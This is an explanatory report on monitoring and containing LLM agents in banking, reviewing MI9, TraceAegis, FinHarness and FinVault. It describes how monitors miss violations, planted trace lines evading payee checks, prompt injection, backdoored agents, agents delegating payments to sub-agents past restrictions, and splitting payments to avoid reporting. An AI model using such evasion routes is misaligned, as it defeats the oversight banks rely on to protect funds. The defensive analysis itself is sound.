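| Waiting for approval | 60 seconds pass with no approval | Violation, which goes to the escalation controller |

State machines suit this job because they are simple. The same events always give the same result, and no language model is involved. The computation for each new event grows only with the number of active rules, and an auditor can read a rule in a minute. Wang and colleagues typically keep rules to fewer than ten events for the same reason.

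#### Whether the money has already left

The rule starts when the agent calls the transfer tool and flags any violation 60 seconds later. If the payment system acts on that call at once, the money may reach the payee within seconds, before the rule flags the violation.

The paper can be read as requiring approval either before or after an action. In one example of an ordering rule, approval comes after a database write. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues say that approval must precede use, and they describe the engine blocking a trade until a person authorises it. The transfer rule protects money only if the payment is held while the state machine waits for approval.

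Szpruch and colleagues state clearly that their design requires approval before any action that writes data or sends something out, and that the software blocks the next step if it would break a rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system called Agent-C that checks even earlier, while the model is still generating the tool call. Agent-C can also check the current state of the tools, but this relies on no other process changing that state in the meantime. That condition may not hold in a bank, where clerks and other agents could be editing the same supplier register.

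Once the payment is on hold, exceeding the 60-second limit should not by itself count as a violation. Suppose a bank makes 200 such transfers a day, and managers take more than a minute over 10% of them. The rule would report 20 violations a day even if every payment was proper. It would also pressure managers to approve payments before checking them. A sensible timeout would return the unsent payment to the queue, and the bank would investigate only if something else was wrong.

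#### An approval that arrives late

Events do not always reach a monitor in the order they happened, so MI9 holds them for a short reordering window and sorts them before applying its rules. Wang and colleagues accept that an event may arrive after the window has closed, and claim this can cause "false negatives but never false positives". They conclude that the system will never halt a legitimate workflow by mistake.

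The transfer rule is a counterexample. Suppose the reordering window is ten seconds:

- 14:00:00: the agent calls the transfer tool.
- 14:00:50: a manager approves the payment, ten seconds inside the limit.
- 14:01:10: the limit and the reordering window have both passed, and the engine reports a violation.
- 14:01:15: the record of the approval arrives, 25 seconds after the manager gave it.

The manager approved in time, so the violation is false. In general, if the manager approves after *a* seconds and the window lasts *w* seconds, a delivery delay of more than 60 + *w* − *a* seconds produces a false violation. When the approval comes near the deadline, even a short delay can produce one.

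The claim fails here because the rule treats a missing event as evidence of wrongdoing. It is more plausible for a rule that looks for a forbidden event, such as a payment to a blocked country. If the record of that payment never arrives, the engine misses the violation, but the missing record does not cause a false alarm.

A bank can prevent most of these false violations by having the engine query the approval system directly before it reports a timeout. A simpler safeguard is for the payment system to refuse any instruction without a valid approval attached, because that check does not depend on when log entries arrive.

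Wang and colleagues would rather miss a violation than halt legitimate work, because they argue that halting it is often the worse error. That may be true for a trading desk, but a mistaken hold on a supplier payment usually delays it by only a few hours, while a missed violation can mean losing the whole sum.

#### Tying an approval to one payment

MI9 keeps the state of its rules separately for each agent. Suppose the supplier agent requests a transfer to a caterer at 14:00:00 and another to a builder at 14:00:20, and a manager approves the caterer's payment at 14:00:40. That approval would satisfy a rule that waits for "an approval", so the builder's payment could go through without its own. Priority rules settle conflicts between overlapping patterns, but the paper does not explain how MI9 would match an approval to a particular payment.

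*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a more expressive language for such rules, metric first-order temporal logic. It can refer to the data in an event as well as the event's type and time. A rule can therefore require that any irreversible action on an object follow an approval for that same object. For a payment, the object should include the payee, the account and the amount, so that the agent can't obtain approval for £500 and then send £50,000.

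#### A rule for changed bank details

A sequence rule suits the case of the overwritten supplier account. The bank could keep a small state machine for each supplier, starting in the state "confirmed". An edit to the supplier's account number changes the state to "unconfirmed", and only a clerk who has telephoned the supplier on a previously verified number can change it back. The bank holds any payment to an unconfirmed supplier.

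This rule has no time limit and must outlast the agent's session. By default, MI9 deletes a state machine when the agent's session ends, so an edit made on Monday would not affect a payment made in a new session on Friday. Wang and colleagues say these restrictions are configurable, but a bank that copied the defaults would miss the fraud this rule is meant to catch. The state belongs with the supplier's record, where every agent and clerk who pays that supplier will see it.

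### Measuring drift

Sequence rules catch only the patterns that someone has written down. To detect other changes, MI9 compares an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline learned from past runs. It keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent uses its tools differently when paying invoices than when preparing documents for an audit. If the agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour fits that goal.

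For measurements such as response time, Wang and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. For the mix of tools and events, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. If the old shares are *p*, the new shares are *q* and *m* is the average of the two for each tool, the divergence is:

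JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The result is in bits. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no tools in common.

Suppose 70% of the supplier agent's calls normally fetch documents, 25% look up suppliers and 5% create payment instructions. This week the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The averages of the old and new shares are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The old shares contribute 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.60) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.35), which is about 0.0343. The same sum for the new shares is about 0.0316. Payment instructions add nothing to either sum, because their share did not change. The divergence is half the total of the two sums, or about 0.033 bits.

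How strongly a value of 0.033 bits suggests a change depends on how often the agent's ordinary work produces a value at least as large, not on where it falls between 0 and 1. If the week contained only 20 calls, each drawn independently from the old shares, chance alone would produce 0.033 or more about 18% of the time. With 1,000 calls, chance would produce about 0.0004 bits on average, and 0.033 would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

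Real calls are not independent. One invoice that covers sixty purchase orders adds sixty document requests at once, and month-ends may differ from mid-month. So the bank should calculate the divergence for many past weeks and see where this week's value falls among them. MI9 sets its thresholds from past variation for this reason. But if a threshold keeps adjusting, a slow change for the worse can go undetected, as it can with any learned baseline.

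The formula ignores what each tool does, so the value would still be 0.033 if the middle share belonged to register edits instead of lookups. It would also be 0.033 if every payment this week had gone to the wrong account, because the share of payment instructions would still be 5%. A single register edit among 1,000 calls, from an agent that had never made one, adds only about 0.0005 bits, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A direct rule works much better for rare and serious actions like this.

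In Wang and colleagues' design, a drift signal raises the agent's risk in the escalation controller but does not count as a violation by itself. If the signal persists, the bank may monitor the agent more closely, review its permissions or ask a person to look into it.

### Containing an agent without shutting it down

Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause losses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that buys a position and is about to hedge it (make a second trade that offsets the risk). Stopping the agent between the two trades leaves the bank exposed to the market. Payments have a similar problem. If the bank shuts down the supplier agent after it sends a payment but before it marks the invoice as paid, a fresh run may find the invoice still open and pay it again.

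MI9 therefore has four levels of containment, with shutdown in reserve for critical violations that these levels fail to control:

| Level | What MI9 does | What it would mean for the supplier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keeps the agent running, records more and adds human checks on high-risk decisions | A clerk approves payments that a preset rule would normally release |
| Planning intervention | Lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and goals until a person has reviewed them | The agent completes the open invoice and starts no others |
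| Tool restriction | Withdraws some tools or replaces them with read-only versions | The agent can still read invoices but cannot pay them or edit the register |
| Execution isolation | Moves the agent to a controlled environment where tool calls return realistic answers but have no effect | The agent carries on "paying" suppliers while investigators observe, and no money moves |

The order is not entirely suited to payments. If the open invoice contains an injected instruction, planning intervention lets the agent finish the task the attacker wants done. The bank should hold a suspicious payment at once, whatever it decides about the agent. Under tool restriction, an agent with read-only access can still collect customer data. Isolation leaves staff to find every simulated payment and make the legitimate ones.

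Restrictions on an agent also have to cover its sub-agents. If the bank removes an agent's payment tool but leaves a sub-agent with one, the first agent can delegate the payment to the sub-agent. MI9 records which agent created which, and can withdraw the permission from an agent and all its sub-agents.

Each bank must decide which violations lead to which level. The paper's formula picks the most probable level given the agent's tier, the context and the bank's policy, but the paper gives no method for estimating those probabilities. In an example table for a trading agent in the highest tier, the bank monitors the agent more closely if its behaviour departs from the strategy by more than two standard deviations, restricts its tools if it tries to trade an instrument it is not authorised to trade, and isolates it if a position exceeds 150% of its limit.

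If the measure follows a normal distribution, ordinary variation exceeds the two-deviation threshold about 4.6% of the time, so a daily check would raise a false alarm roughly once a month. That is tolerable when the only consequence is closer monitoring. The 150% threshold is harder to defend as a main safeguard, because the order system can refuse any trade that would take the position above 100%.

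Szpruch and colleagues are stricter for the highest tier, where any violation interrupts execution immediately and the bank must have a way to reverse or limit the damage. A bank can partly reconcile the two approaches by treating an action separately from the agent that proposed it. It can refuse a bad payment immediately and still let the agent record which invoices it has already paid. The approaches still conflict over the half-finished hedge, because refusing the action leaves the bank exposed.

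### The evaluation on synthetic scenarios

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 671 with an attack or another problem and 362 without. About a third were set in finance or banking. The researchers compared MI9 with two combinations of existing tools in their default configurations: OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent, and LangSmith with Open Policy Agent. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, LangSmith is a commercial product for tracing language-model applications, and Open Policy Agent is a program that checks requests against written rules.

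| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations preceded by a warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Reported "false positive rate" | 0.0121 | 0.0242 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. MI9's rules do not use a language model, and the judge worked from separate prompts and did not see the hidden labels. But it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only the agents' actions or also what each monitoring system would have recorded. If it wrote both, the test would partly measure Gemini's predictions of what such systems do.

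Synthetic traces are reasonable to use because real attacks are rare and dangerous to stage in a working bank, but they are likely to be tidier than real traces. A model that invents a skipped approval will tend to make it visible in the log. Szpruch and colleagues warn that language-model checkers used as live controls tend to accept an answer because it is plausible and well written, and a model that scores an experiment may have the same weakness.

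The detection figures also weaken the case for recording cognitive events such as goals, plans and memory reads. The OpenTelemetry combination recorded none of these and still detected 94% of violations. If most violations began in steps it could not record, it should have detected far fewer.

For payments, the share of attempts blocked matters more than the share detected. MI9 detected almost every violation but blocked only 57.8% of attempts, so more than two in five went ahead. This is much better than either alternative, but far from enough to replace human approval. The scenarios also match the supplier agent's risks poorly, because 149 involved prompt injection but only nine involved privilege escalation and four involved insider threat.

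Wang and colleagues calculate their reported "false positive rate" by dividing false alarms by all detections, which gives one minus precision, instead of by all harmless actions, as is usual. For the invented monitor in the table of 1,000 actions, their measure would be 75%, although the usual false positive rate was 5%.

This matters because about 65% of the test scenarios contained a violation, and almost any monitor has high precision when most cases are bad. The paper labels 0.0121 as a percentage, but it may well be a fraction, or 1.2%. If it is, and if each scenario produces at most one alert, MI9 would have raised about eight false alarms in the 362 harmless scenarios, a false positive rate of about 2.3%. If only one action in 1,000 were bad, about 24 of every 25 alerts from a monitor with that rate would be false.

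Wang and colleagues say that MI9 needs validation in live systems and that attackers might target the monitor. Nobody appears to have published a test of MI9 on real traces since. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), a later paper on a related design, cites only the synthetic scenarios.

### Sequence rules on recorded runs

The closest later evidence comes from Kekatos and colleagues, who tested the same general technique but not MI9 itself. They took runs recorded by earlier researchers and replayed them through a monitor with five general rules. Each rule requires an approval or similar step before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The main source of runs was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. One of its four settings is banking.

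In runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In the banking setting, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The 79.2% figure is imprecise because each setting has only about 30 harmless runs, but it is far too high for a bank to block payments based on these flags.

Most of the problem comes from the recordings. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval before payment flags every payment, and a simple search for payment calls would have given the same result. The benchmarks also record no timestamps, so they can't be used to test anything like MI9's 60-second limit. These results show that a rule requiring approval is useless without approval records, but they provide little evidence of how a sequence rule would perform in a bank that records approvals properly.

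The rules flagged attacks earlier than MI9's transfer rule would lead one to expect. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule flagged the harmful call itself, which is early enough if the bank checks calls before they run. The rules missed the remaining 29.9%. The replay cannot show how an agent would have reacted to a block, such as whether it would have tried another route.

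Kekatos and colleagues also replayed 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which individually harmless calls add up to a harmful sequence. The rules flagged 71.8% of them, and three independent monitoring programs flagged exactly the same cases. The misses therefore came from the rules and the recordings, so a better monitoring program would not have helped.

In one of the missed cases, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named "confirm for deletion" and then deleted the record. The monitor counted the confirmation call as an approval and raised no alert. In a bank, an approval should count only if it comes from a system that the agent cannot operate. MI9's transfer rule accepts approval from "an agent with a manager-role", so a bank that adopted it would need to ensure that this means a human manager.

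Attackers can also write to the trace more directly. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where a payee's details came from, which discriminated better than the general ones. One planted line was enough to evade a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They closed this gap by tying the details to the lookup that produced them, without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

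Even the stricter check would pass a payment to the supplier agent's overwritten account, because the new number would come from a genuine lookup in the register. The rule for changed bank details would hold that payment.

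## Learning normal behaviour from past runs: TraceAegis

MI9's learned baseline covers measurements such as response time and the mix of tools an agent uses. A monitor can also learn the usual order and content of an agent's tool calls and flag any run that departs from them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor. The researchers are based at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay.

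TraceAegis uses only the inputs, results and order of the tool calls in a trace. A bank can collect these at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so the method also suits an agent whose supplier keeps its prompts secret.

### How TraceAegis builds its baseline

The paper's main example is an agent at a clinic. A patient describes symptoms, and the agent looks up the standard keywords for them, uses a triage tool to find which departments fit, and fetches a checklist from each department.

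TraceAegis first gives every tool a level. It starts with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any past trace, then adjusts the level until all the traces are consistent. The keyword tool is on level 1 and the triage tool is on level 2. The department tools share level 3 because the agent contacts departments in different orders.

The software then splits each trace into units with one tool per level. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one with keywords, triage and orthopaedics, and the other with keywords, triage and psychiatry. An unusual combination of departments therefore does not look abnormal if each department is familiar by itself.

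TraceAegis next derives the behavioural constraints. A language model reads each unit and writes a rule that links conditions to an action, such as "knee pain" to an orthopaedics visit. It then merges rules that share a sequence of tools, so the orthopaedics rule might cover both knee pain and arm pain.

TraceAegis splits a new trace the same way and checks whether each unit has occurred before. If they all have, a language model compares the conditions in the new trace with those in the learned rules. TraceAegis flags the trace if either check fails.

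### A normal trace and an abnormal one

Suppose a patient reports ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent calls the keyword tool, the triage tool, orthopaedics and then psychiatry. Both units are familiar and the symptoms fit the departments, so the trace passes. It would also pass if the agent contacted psychiatry first.

Another patient reports foot pain, and the agent calls the keyword tool, the triage tool and then the ear, nose and throat department. This sequence also appears in past runs, because other patients have needed that department. But foot pain does not meet the conditions in the learned rule, so TraceAegis flags the trace.

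The first check can miss a skipped step. Suppose the supplier agent always opens the invoice, then looks up the supplier and fetches the purchase order (either can come first), then creates the payment. The lookup and the purchase order share a level, so a normal trace splits into "invoice, lookup, payment" and "invoice, purchase order, payment". If the agent skips the purchase order, the trace contains only the first unit, which also appears in normal traces, so the check passes. A written rule that requires both steps before any payment would catch the omission.

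The comparison of conditions is also loose. The language model is instructed to accept a set of conditions if at least one item is similar, to tolerate extra or missing items, and to let an empty value match anything. This makes sense for symptoms, which patients describe in many ways. But in a payment, the model could accept a wrong account number because the supplier name is correct. A bank should use ordinary software to check that account numbers match exactly.

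### The test results

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a procurement agent for a simulated car manufacturer. The procurement agent finds the division that handles an item, sorts the request by budget and purchasing method, and submits it. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones.

Half of the abnormal traces were unfamiliar and malicious. For example, a user asks the clinic agent to search for sensitive files, or a tool's response contains an injected command. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content, such as a supplier audit request sent to the equipment division instead of the services division.

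The researchers asked five language models to judge the traces directly, then used the same models inside TraceAegis. The table shows the results for the two models that did best inside TraceAegis, first on their own and then with it. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into a score with a maximum of 1. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and accuracy, which imply 300 harmless traces in each test.

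| Agent and model | F1 | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 → 0.965 | 78% → 96% | 5% → 3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 → 0.948 | 78% → 97% | 2% → 8% |
| Procurement, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 → 0.932 | 76% → 93% | 4% → 7% |
| Procurement, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 → 0.936 | 49% → 93% | 2% → 6% |

Detection improved a lot, but false alarms rose in three of the four cases. With a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis reached an F1 of only 0.814 for the clinic and 0.739 for procurement. The paper compares TraceAegis only with language models, so it does not show whether handwritten rules or a simpler statistical detector would do as well.

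Without trace splitting, F1 on the clinic traces fell to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B, both lower than the models scored alone. The rules had mixed symptoms from several departments.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's testers altered the order or content of the agent's steps, and TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 changes. In one, the agent wrote its final report before the step that was meant to verify the findings. Liu and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for this test.

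These tests differ from banking because none of the three agents sends money, opens customer records or waits for a clerk's approval, and all follow a largely fixed workflow. The procurement agent is the closest match. Its most relevant results are for familiar sequences with the wrong content, because a diverted supplier payment has the same steps as a proper one. Both models in the table missed 20 of those 150 traces, although they caught all 150 with unfamiliar sequences. A wrong division is also probably easier to notice than a wrong account number. TraceAegis checks runs after they finish, so it cannot hold a payment.

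### Later evidence on learned baselines

Nobody appears to have repeated the TraceAegis experiments in 2026, but later work gives reasons to expect lower scores in practice.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on recorded agent sessions and measured how often they ranked an attacked session above a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A detector given only tool names and similar metadata scored 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, but 0.64 when they shared none, because it had partly learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. A detector given the inputs and responses fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89. Zavrak did not run TraceAegis, but TraceAegis's scores may be inflated in the same way because its training and test traces come from the same fixed workflows.

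Attacks that changed only a tool's input were the hardest to find, and Zavrak's detector caught 21 of the 57. Changing the account number in a payment instruction is an attack of this kind.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tests a related idea on AgentDojo's simulated banking agent. The system learns where the values in a tool call normally come from, but unlike TraceAegis it also trains on labelled attacks. On tasks similar to its training data, it allowed 97.9% of harmless banking runs and blocked 98.7% of attacks. On AgentDojo's own banking tasks, which it had not seen, it allowed 77.8% of harmless runs (out of a few dozen at most) and blocked 91.9% of attacks.

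Part of the drop occurred because requests in the training data usually stated at least one sensitive detail, such as the payee's account, while AgentDojo's requests left the agent to find the details in a file. The detector had learned to treat taking such details from a file as suspicious. An agent that pays suppliers routinely takes payment details from invoices, so a bank would need to train the detector on its own kind of work.

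### What moves a baseline without wrongdoing

Even a baseline built from the right work will not stay accurate. These are ordinary reasons why the supplier agent's traces might change:

| Change | Effect on the traces | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier of the model releases a new version | The order, number and timing of calls may shift on every task | Test the new version and build a new baseline |
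| Staff change the agent's instructions | For example, one extra lookup per invoice to check a tax number | Approve the change and update the affected steps |
| The agent gets a new tool | Every sequence that includes the tool is unfamiliar | List the expected sequences before launch |
| Month-end | More runs and longer delays, with the same steps in each run | Compare with earlier month-ends |
| A new product | New kinds of document, such as lease invoices with no delivery record | Build a separate baseline for the product |

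Changing the model can severely reduce a detector's accuracy. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models. In half of them, the agent had a backdoor, meaning that certain inputs triggered harmful behaviour. Detectors trained on one model's traces were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, no better than guessing. Training on traces from all six models, with the source model of each trace as an extra input, brought accuracy to 90.6%.

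Timing varied most between models, while the dependencies between steps were stable. This supports using baselines built on the order of steps, as in TraceAegis. However, Sanna used simulated attacks and compared different models, whereas two versions of one model are probably more alike. Some of the timing differences may also have come from the suppliers' servers.

A model can apparently change without a new name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in which an effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, which is plausible but unconfirmed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This is weaker evidence, because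 a model's output can vary by chance. Still, a bank should not assume that a model is unchanged just because its version name is the same.

### Telling a changed model from a compromised agent

When the baseline shifts, the bank needs to know whether the work, the model or somebody's intentions have changed. It can first check whether the work has changed by comparing the mix of invoices with earlier weeks. In *Model Risk Management for LLMs*, Gallagher and Kisiala likewise distinguish changes in a model's inputs from changes in its outputs and in the relationship between the two.

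If the invoices look the same, performance monitoring can help. This means tracking how well and how smoothly the agent does its job, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. The signals differ in useful ways:

| Signal | Suggests a changed model | Suggests a compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version log | The odd behaviour starts with a logged change | No logged change fits the timing |
| Task accuracy | Shifts across many suppliers | Holds steady, or falls for a few suppliers |
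| Error rate | The same formatting mistake appears in many runs | Failed calls cluster around one document, clerk or credential |
| Refusals | The agent starts refusing ordinary invoices | The agent refuses documents from one sender |
| Latency | Every model call becomes slower or faster | A few runs take longer because of extra tool calls |

The bank can also run a fixed set of old invoices through the agent every day, with simulated tools. Since the invoices stay the same, a lasting change in the results suggests that the model or its set-up has changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends test cases like these. It also recommends pinning the model, which means staying on a named version until the organisation chooses to move.

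Investigators can replay a suspicious run's stored inputs several times on both the old and the new version. If both versions propose the odd payment, the cause is probably in the inputs, such as an injected instruction. If only the new version does, the update contributed, but the invoice may still contain an injection that the old version ignored, so someone has to read the document in either case.

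Performance figures are much less useful for detecting isolated misconduct. Suppose the agent handles 200 invoices a day and gets 97% right. It makes six errors on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so one diverted payment a day would not stand out. The payment might not count as an error if the bank measures accuracy by whether the agent cleared the invoice.

A genuine update can also raise average accuracy while the new model fails on cases the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this in a study of five updates within model families. No single signal, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would fail.

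A model can be both changed and compromised if somebody has tampered with the new version. The fixed invoices will not expose the tampering unless one of them happens to contain the trigger. An attacker could also strike just after an update, when staff expect odd behaviour. A version change may explain an increase in alerts, but it does not justify releasing a payment on hold.

### Too little history for a new agent

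A new agent has no past runs, and a short history makes legitimate but rare work look abnormal. Suppose 10% of the supplier agent's runs follow one of 20 rare but proper sequences, each occurring once in 200 runs. After 100 runs, the chance that the bank has not yet seen a particular sequence is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%, so about 6% of future runs would raise a false alarm for this reason alone. After 500 runs, this false alarm rate falls to 0.8%.

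In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a monitoring framework for financial institutions that requires at least 500 sample runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. A count alone isn't enough, because at 50 invoices a day the supplier agent would reach 500 runs in ten working days, and those runs might not include a month-end.

The safest way to collect this history is shadow running. The agent receives real invoices and proposes actions, but none of them take effect, and clerks do the work as before. The bank can compare each proposed payment with the one the clerk made, which also shows how often the agent is wrong. The agent still reads real data, so the scope checks must already be in place. The bank also has to simulate the results of actions such as a register edit.

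Handwritten rules are the better choice until the history of past runs is long enough to learn from. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained and tested on AgentDojo's small set of banking tasks, their learned classifier allowed 66.7% of harmless runs, even with some extra training data. A version that combined handwritten checks allowed all the harmless runs and blocked slightly more attacks.

### Misconduct in the training traces

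TraceAegis assumes that past traces are normal. If one of them shows the agent editing a supplier's account and immediately paying it, the method learns that sequence as normal. More data will not correct this, because new traces can add relationships between tools but never remove them. The learned conditions are less vulnerable to bad traces because the language model drops values that appear in only a few traces, though this may also discard rare legitimate values.

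People therefore need to review the training traces. Narayanan and Nagaraj require staff to check at least 10% of them. If 5 of 500 traces are bad, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of the bad ones. It makes more sense to review every distinct sequence once, plus every run that edits the register or pays a new account. Narayanan and Nagaraj have reviewers judge the agent's stated reasoning, but its actions are better evidence. If a bad trace turns up later, the bank should remove it and rebuild the baseline from the rest.

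### Slow change and the frozen reference

Any baseline that a bank keeps updating can absorb a slow change, as MI9's self-adjusting thresholds can. If the supplier agent reads 5% more records each month, it will read about 80% more after a year, and no month will look very different from the one before.

The remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline made up of the traces the bank approved at launch. The bank then compares current behaviour with both last month's behaviour and this baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a fixed baseline like this. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly treats the baseline as something to govern, so it changes only when someone decides to change it, not automatically as the monitor runs.

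The comparison must account for sample size. In simulations, Narayanan and Nagaraj compared the latest 100 runs with a reference built from 500. A threshold that ignored the greater variation in the smaller sample flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents even though nothing had changed. Recalculating the threshold for samples of 100 and 500 fixed this. The simulations used artificial data and large, sudden shifts, so they don't show how quickly the method would detect a gradual one.

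### Re-approval after each change

A frozen reference becomes outdated whenever the bank makes a legitimate change, so each change needs new approval. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rules, a new model version suspends the agent at once. The bank discards the old baseline and recent traces, repeats its tests and builds a new reference before the agent resumes work. Changed instructions also require new tests. At every run, the software compares a hash of the instructions with the approved hash to catch unapproved edits.

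Suspending a payments agent every time its model changes would leave invoices unpaid. If the bank has pinned the old version, it can keep that version running while the new one runs in shadow, then switch once staff have reviewed the new traces. It should keep the old baseline, since comparing it with the new one shows exactly which new behaviours staff approved. If the model changes without notice, there may be no old version to return to, and every payment should need a clerk's approval until the new baseline is ready.

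## Checking each action before it runs: FinHarness

TraceAegis can detect a diverted payment only after the run has finished. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes software that checks each of a finance agent's tool calls before it runs. The software combines fixed scoring rules with model judges (language models that assess another model's actions). It targets long requests in which every step looks harmless on its own, such as a series of routine lookups that ends in a transfer.

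### The three components

The query monitor scores the user's request without using a language model. The main verb scores between 0 and 0.80, with reading at the low end and overriding a control at the top. An amount above 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) scores 0.40, and so does a high-risk product. The monitor combines them as follows:

request score = 0.4 × verb + 0.3 × amount + 0.3 × product

If the monitor detects pressure on the agent or wording typical of an injected instruction, it assigns a score of 0.85 instead of this sum. It also compares each new message with earlier ones. Weak signals fade by 30% with each message, but a strong signal, such as a reference to an approval that does not exist, stops the score from fading for the rest of the session.

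The tool monitor scores the proposed call on five factors: the tool's permission level, dangerous settings, unusual inputs, warning signs in data the agent has already retrieved, and steps in a suspicious order. The tool score is the highest of these five scores. The step score is the higher of the request score and the tool score.

The cascade adds up the last five step scores. If the total is 1.0 or less, a cheaper judge (GPT-4o mini) checks the call; otherwise, a stronger one (GPT-4o) does. The judge labels the call "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and only an "unsafe" label blocks it.

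### One request from start to finish

Suppose a clerk asks the supplier agent to pay a builder's invoice for £40,000, and the invoice gives a new account number. Paying changes data, so the verb scores 0.55. The amount scores 0.40, which gives a request score of 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.34. The request is invented, but the scores follow the published formulas:

| Proposed call | Request score | Tool score | Step score | Running total | Judge |
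|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | Cheaper |
| Look up the builder in the register | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.68 | Cheaper |
| Fetch the purchase order | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.13 | Stronger |
| Change the builder's account number | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.73 | Stronger |
| Create the payment | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.53 | Stronger |

After the second call, the agent has seen two different account numbers, which raises the next tool score to 0.45. The register edit scores 0.60 because it changes important data before anyone has verified the change. The payment tool has the highest permission level.

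For each call, the judge receives the request, the proposed call, the active risk factors and at most two earlier steps, one with a high risk score and one that resembles the current step or involves the same people or accounts. This limit keeps the judge's input short even in long runs.

The running total has two flaws. It partly measures how long a request is, since the first three steps would have added up to 1.02 even if the account numbers had matched. Also, no single step can score more than 0.85, so the first call in a session always goes to the cheaper judge, even if it is an irreversible transfer. A bank should send every payment to the stronger judge.

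### Returning the evidence to the agent

FinHarness also adds the active risk factors and their scores to the agent's input, but not a verdict. For the builder's invoice, the agent would learn that the amount was large and that the retrieved data contained a discrepancy. It could then refuse, change its plan, ask a person or carry on.

This feedback seems to work. Jia and colleagues compared FinHarness with a simpler set-up in which GPT-4o mini judged every step. Out of 107 harmful cases, the agent itself refused 9 under the simpler set-up and 32 under FinHarness. Referrals to a person rose from 15 to 22, while outright blocks fell from 40 to 26 and successful attacks from 28 to 16.

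However, the feedback relies on the agent to act on the warning. That is reasonable if the agent has missed something, but much less so if an injected instruction controls it. An agent that overwrites an account number to meet a deadline may already know the numbers differ. For an irreversible action, an "uncertain" result should therefore put the action on hold instead of leaving the choice to the agent. Jia and colleagues also note that an attacker could plant text that imitates the risk messages, but they did not test this.

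### The FinVault test set

Most of the evidence for FinHarness comes from FinVault (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which simulates financial workplaces in 31 scenarios covering loans, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering checks and risk management. Each scenario has a database that the agent can change, tools with permission levels, and an audit log.

The scenarios contain 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations. About 35% involve breaches of compliance rules and 28% involve fraudulent approvals. The rest involve bypassed permissions (18%), leaked information (12%) and actions hidden from auditors (7%). Each weakness has eight harmful cases and one legitimate case, for totals of 856 and 107.

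In one scenario, the agent reviews cross-border payments. It can check sanctions lists with a low-level tool and send money with a high-level one. In one harmful outcome, the agent splits a $50,000 payment into ten payments of $5,000, which avoids a report to the authorities.

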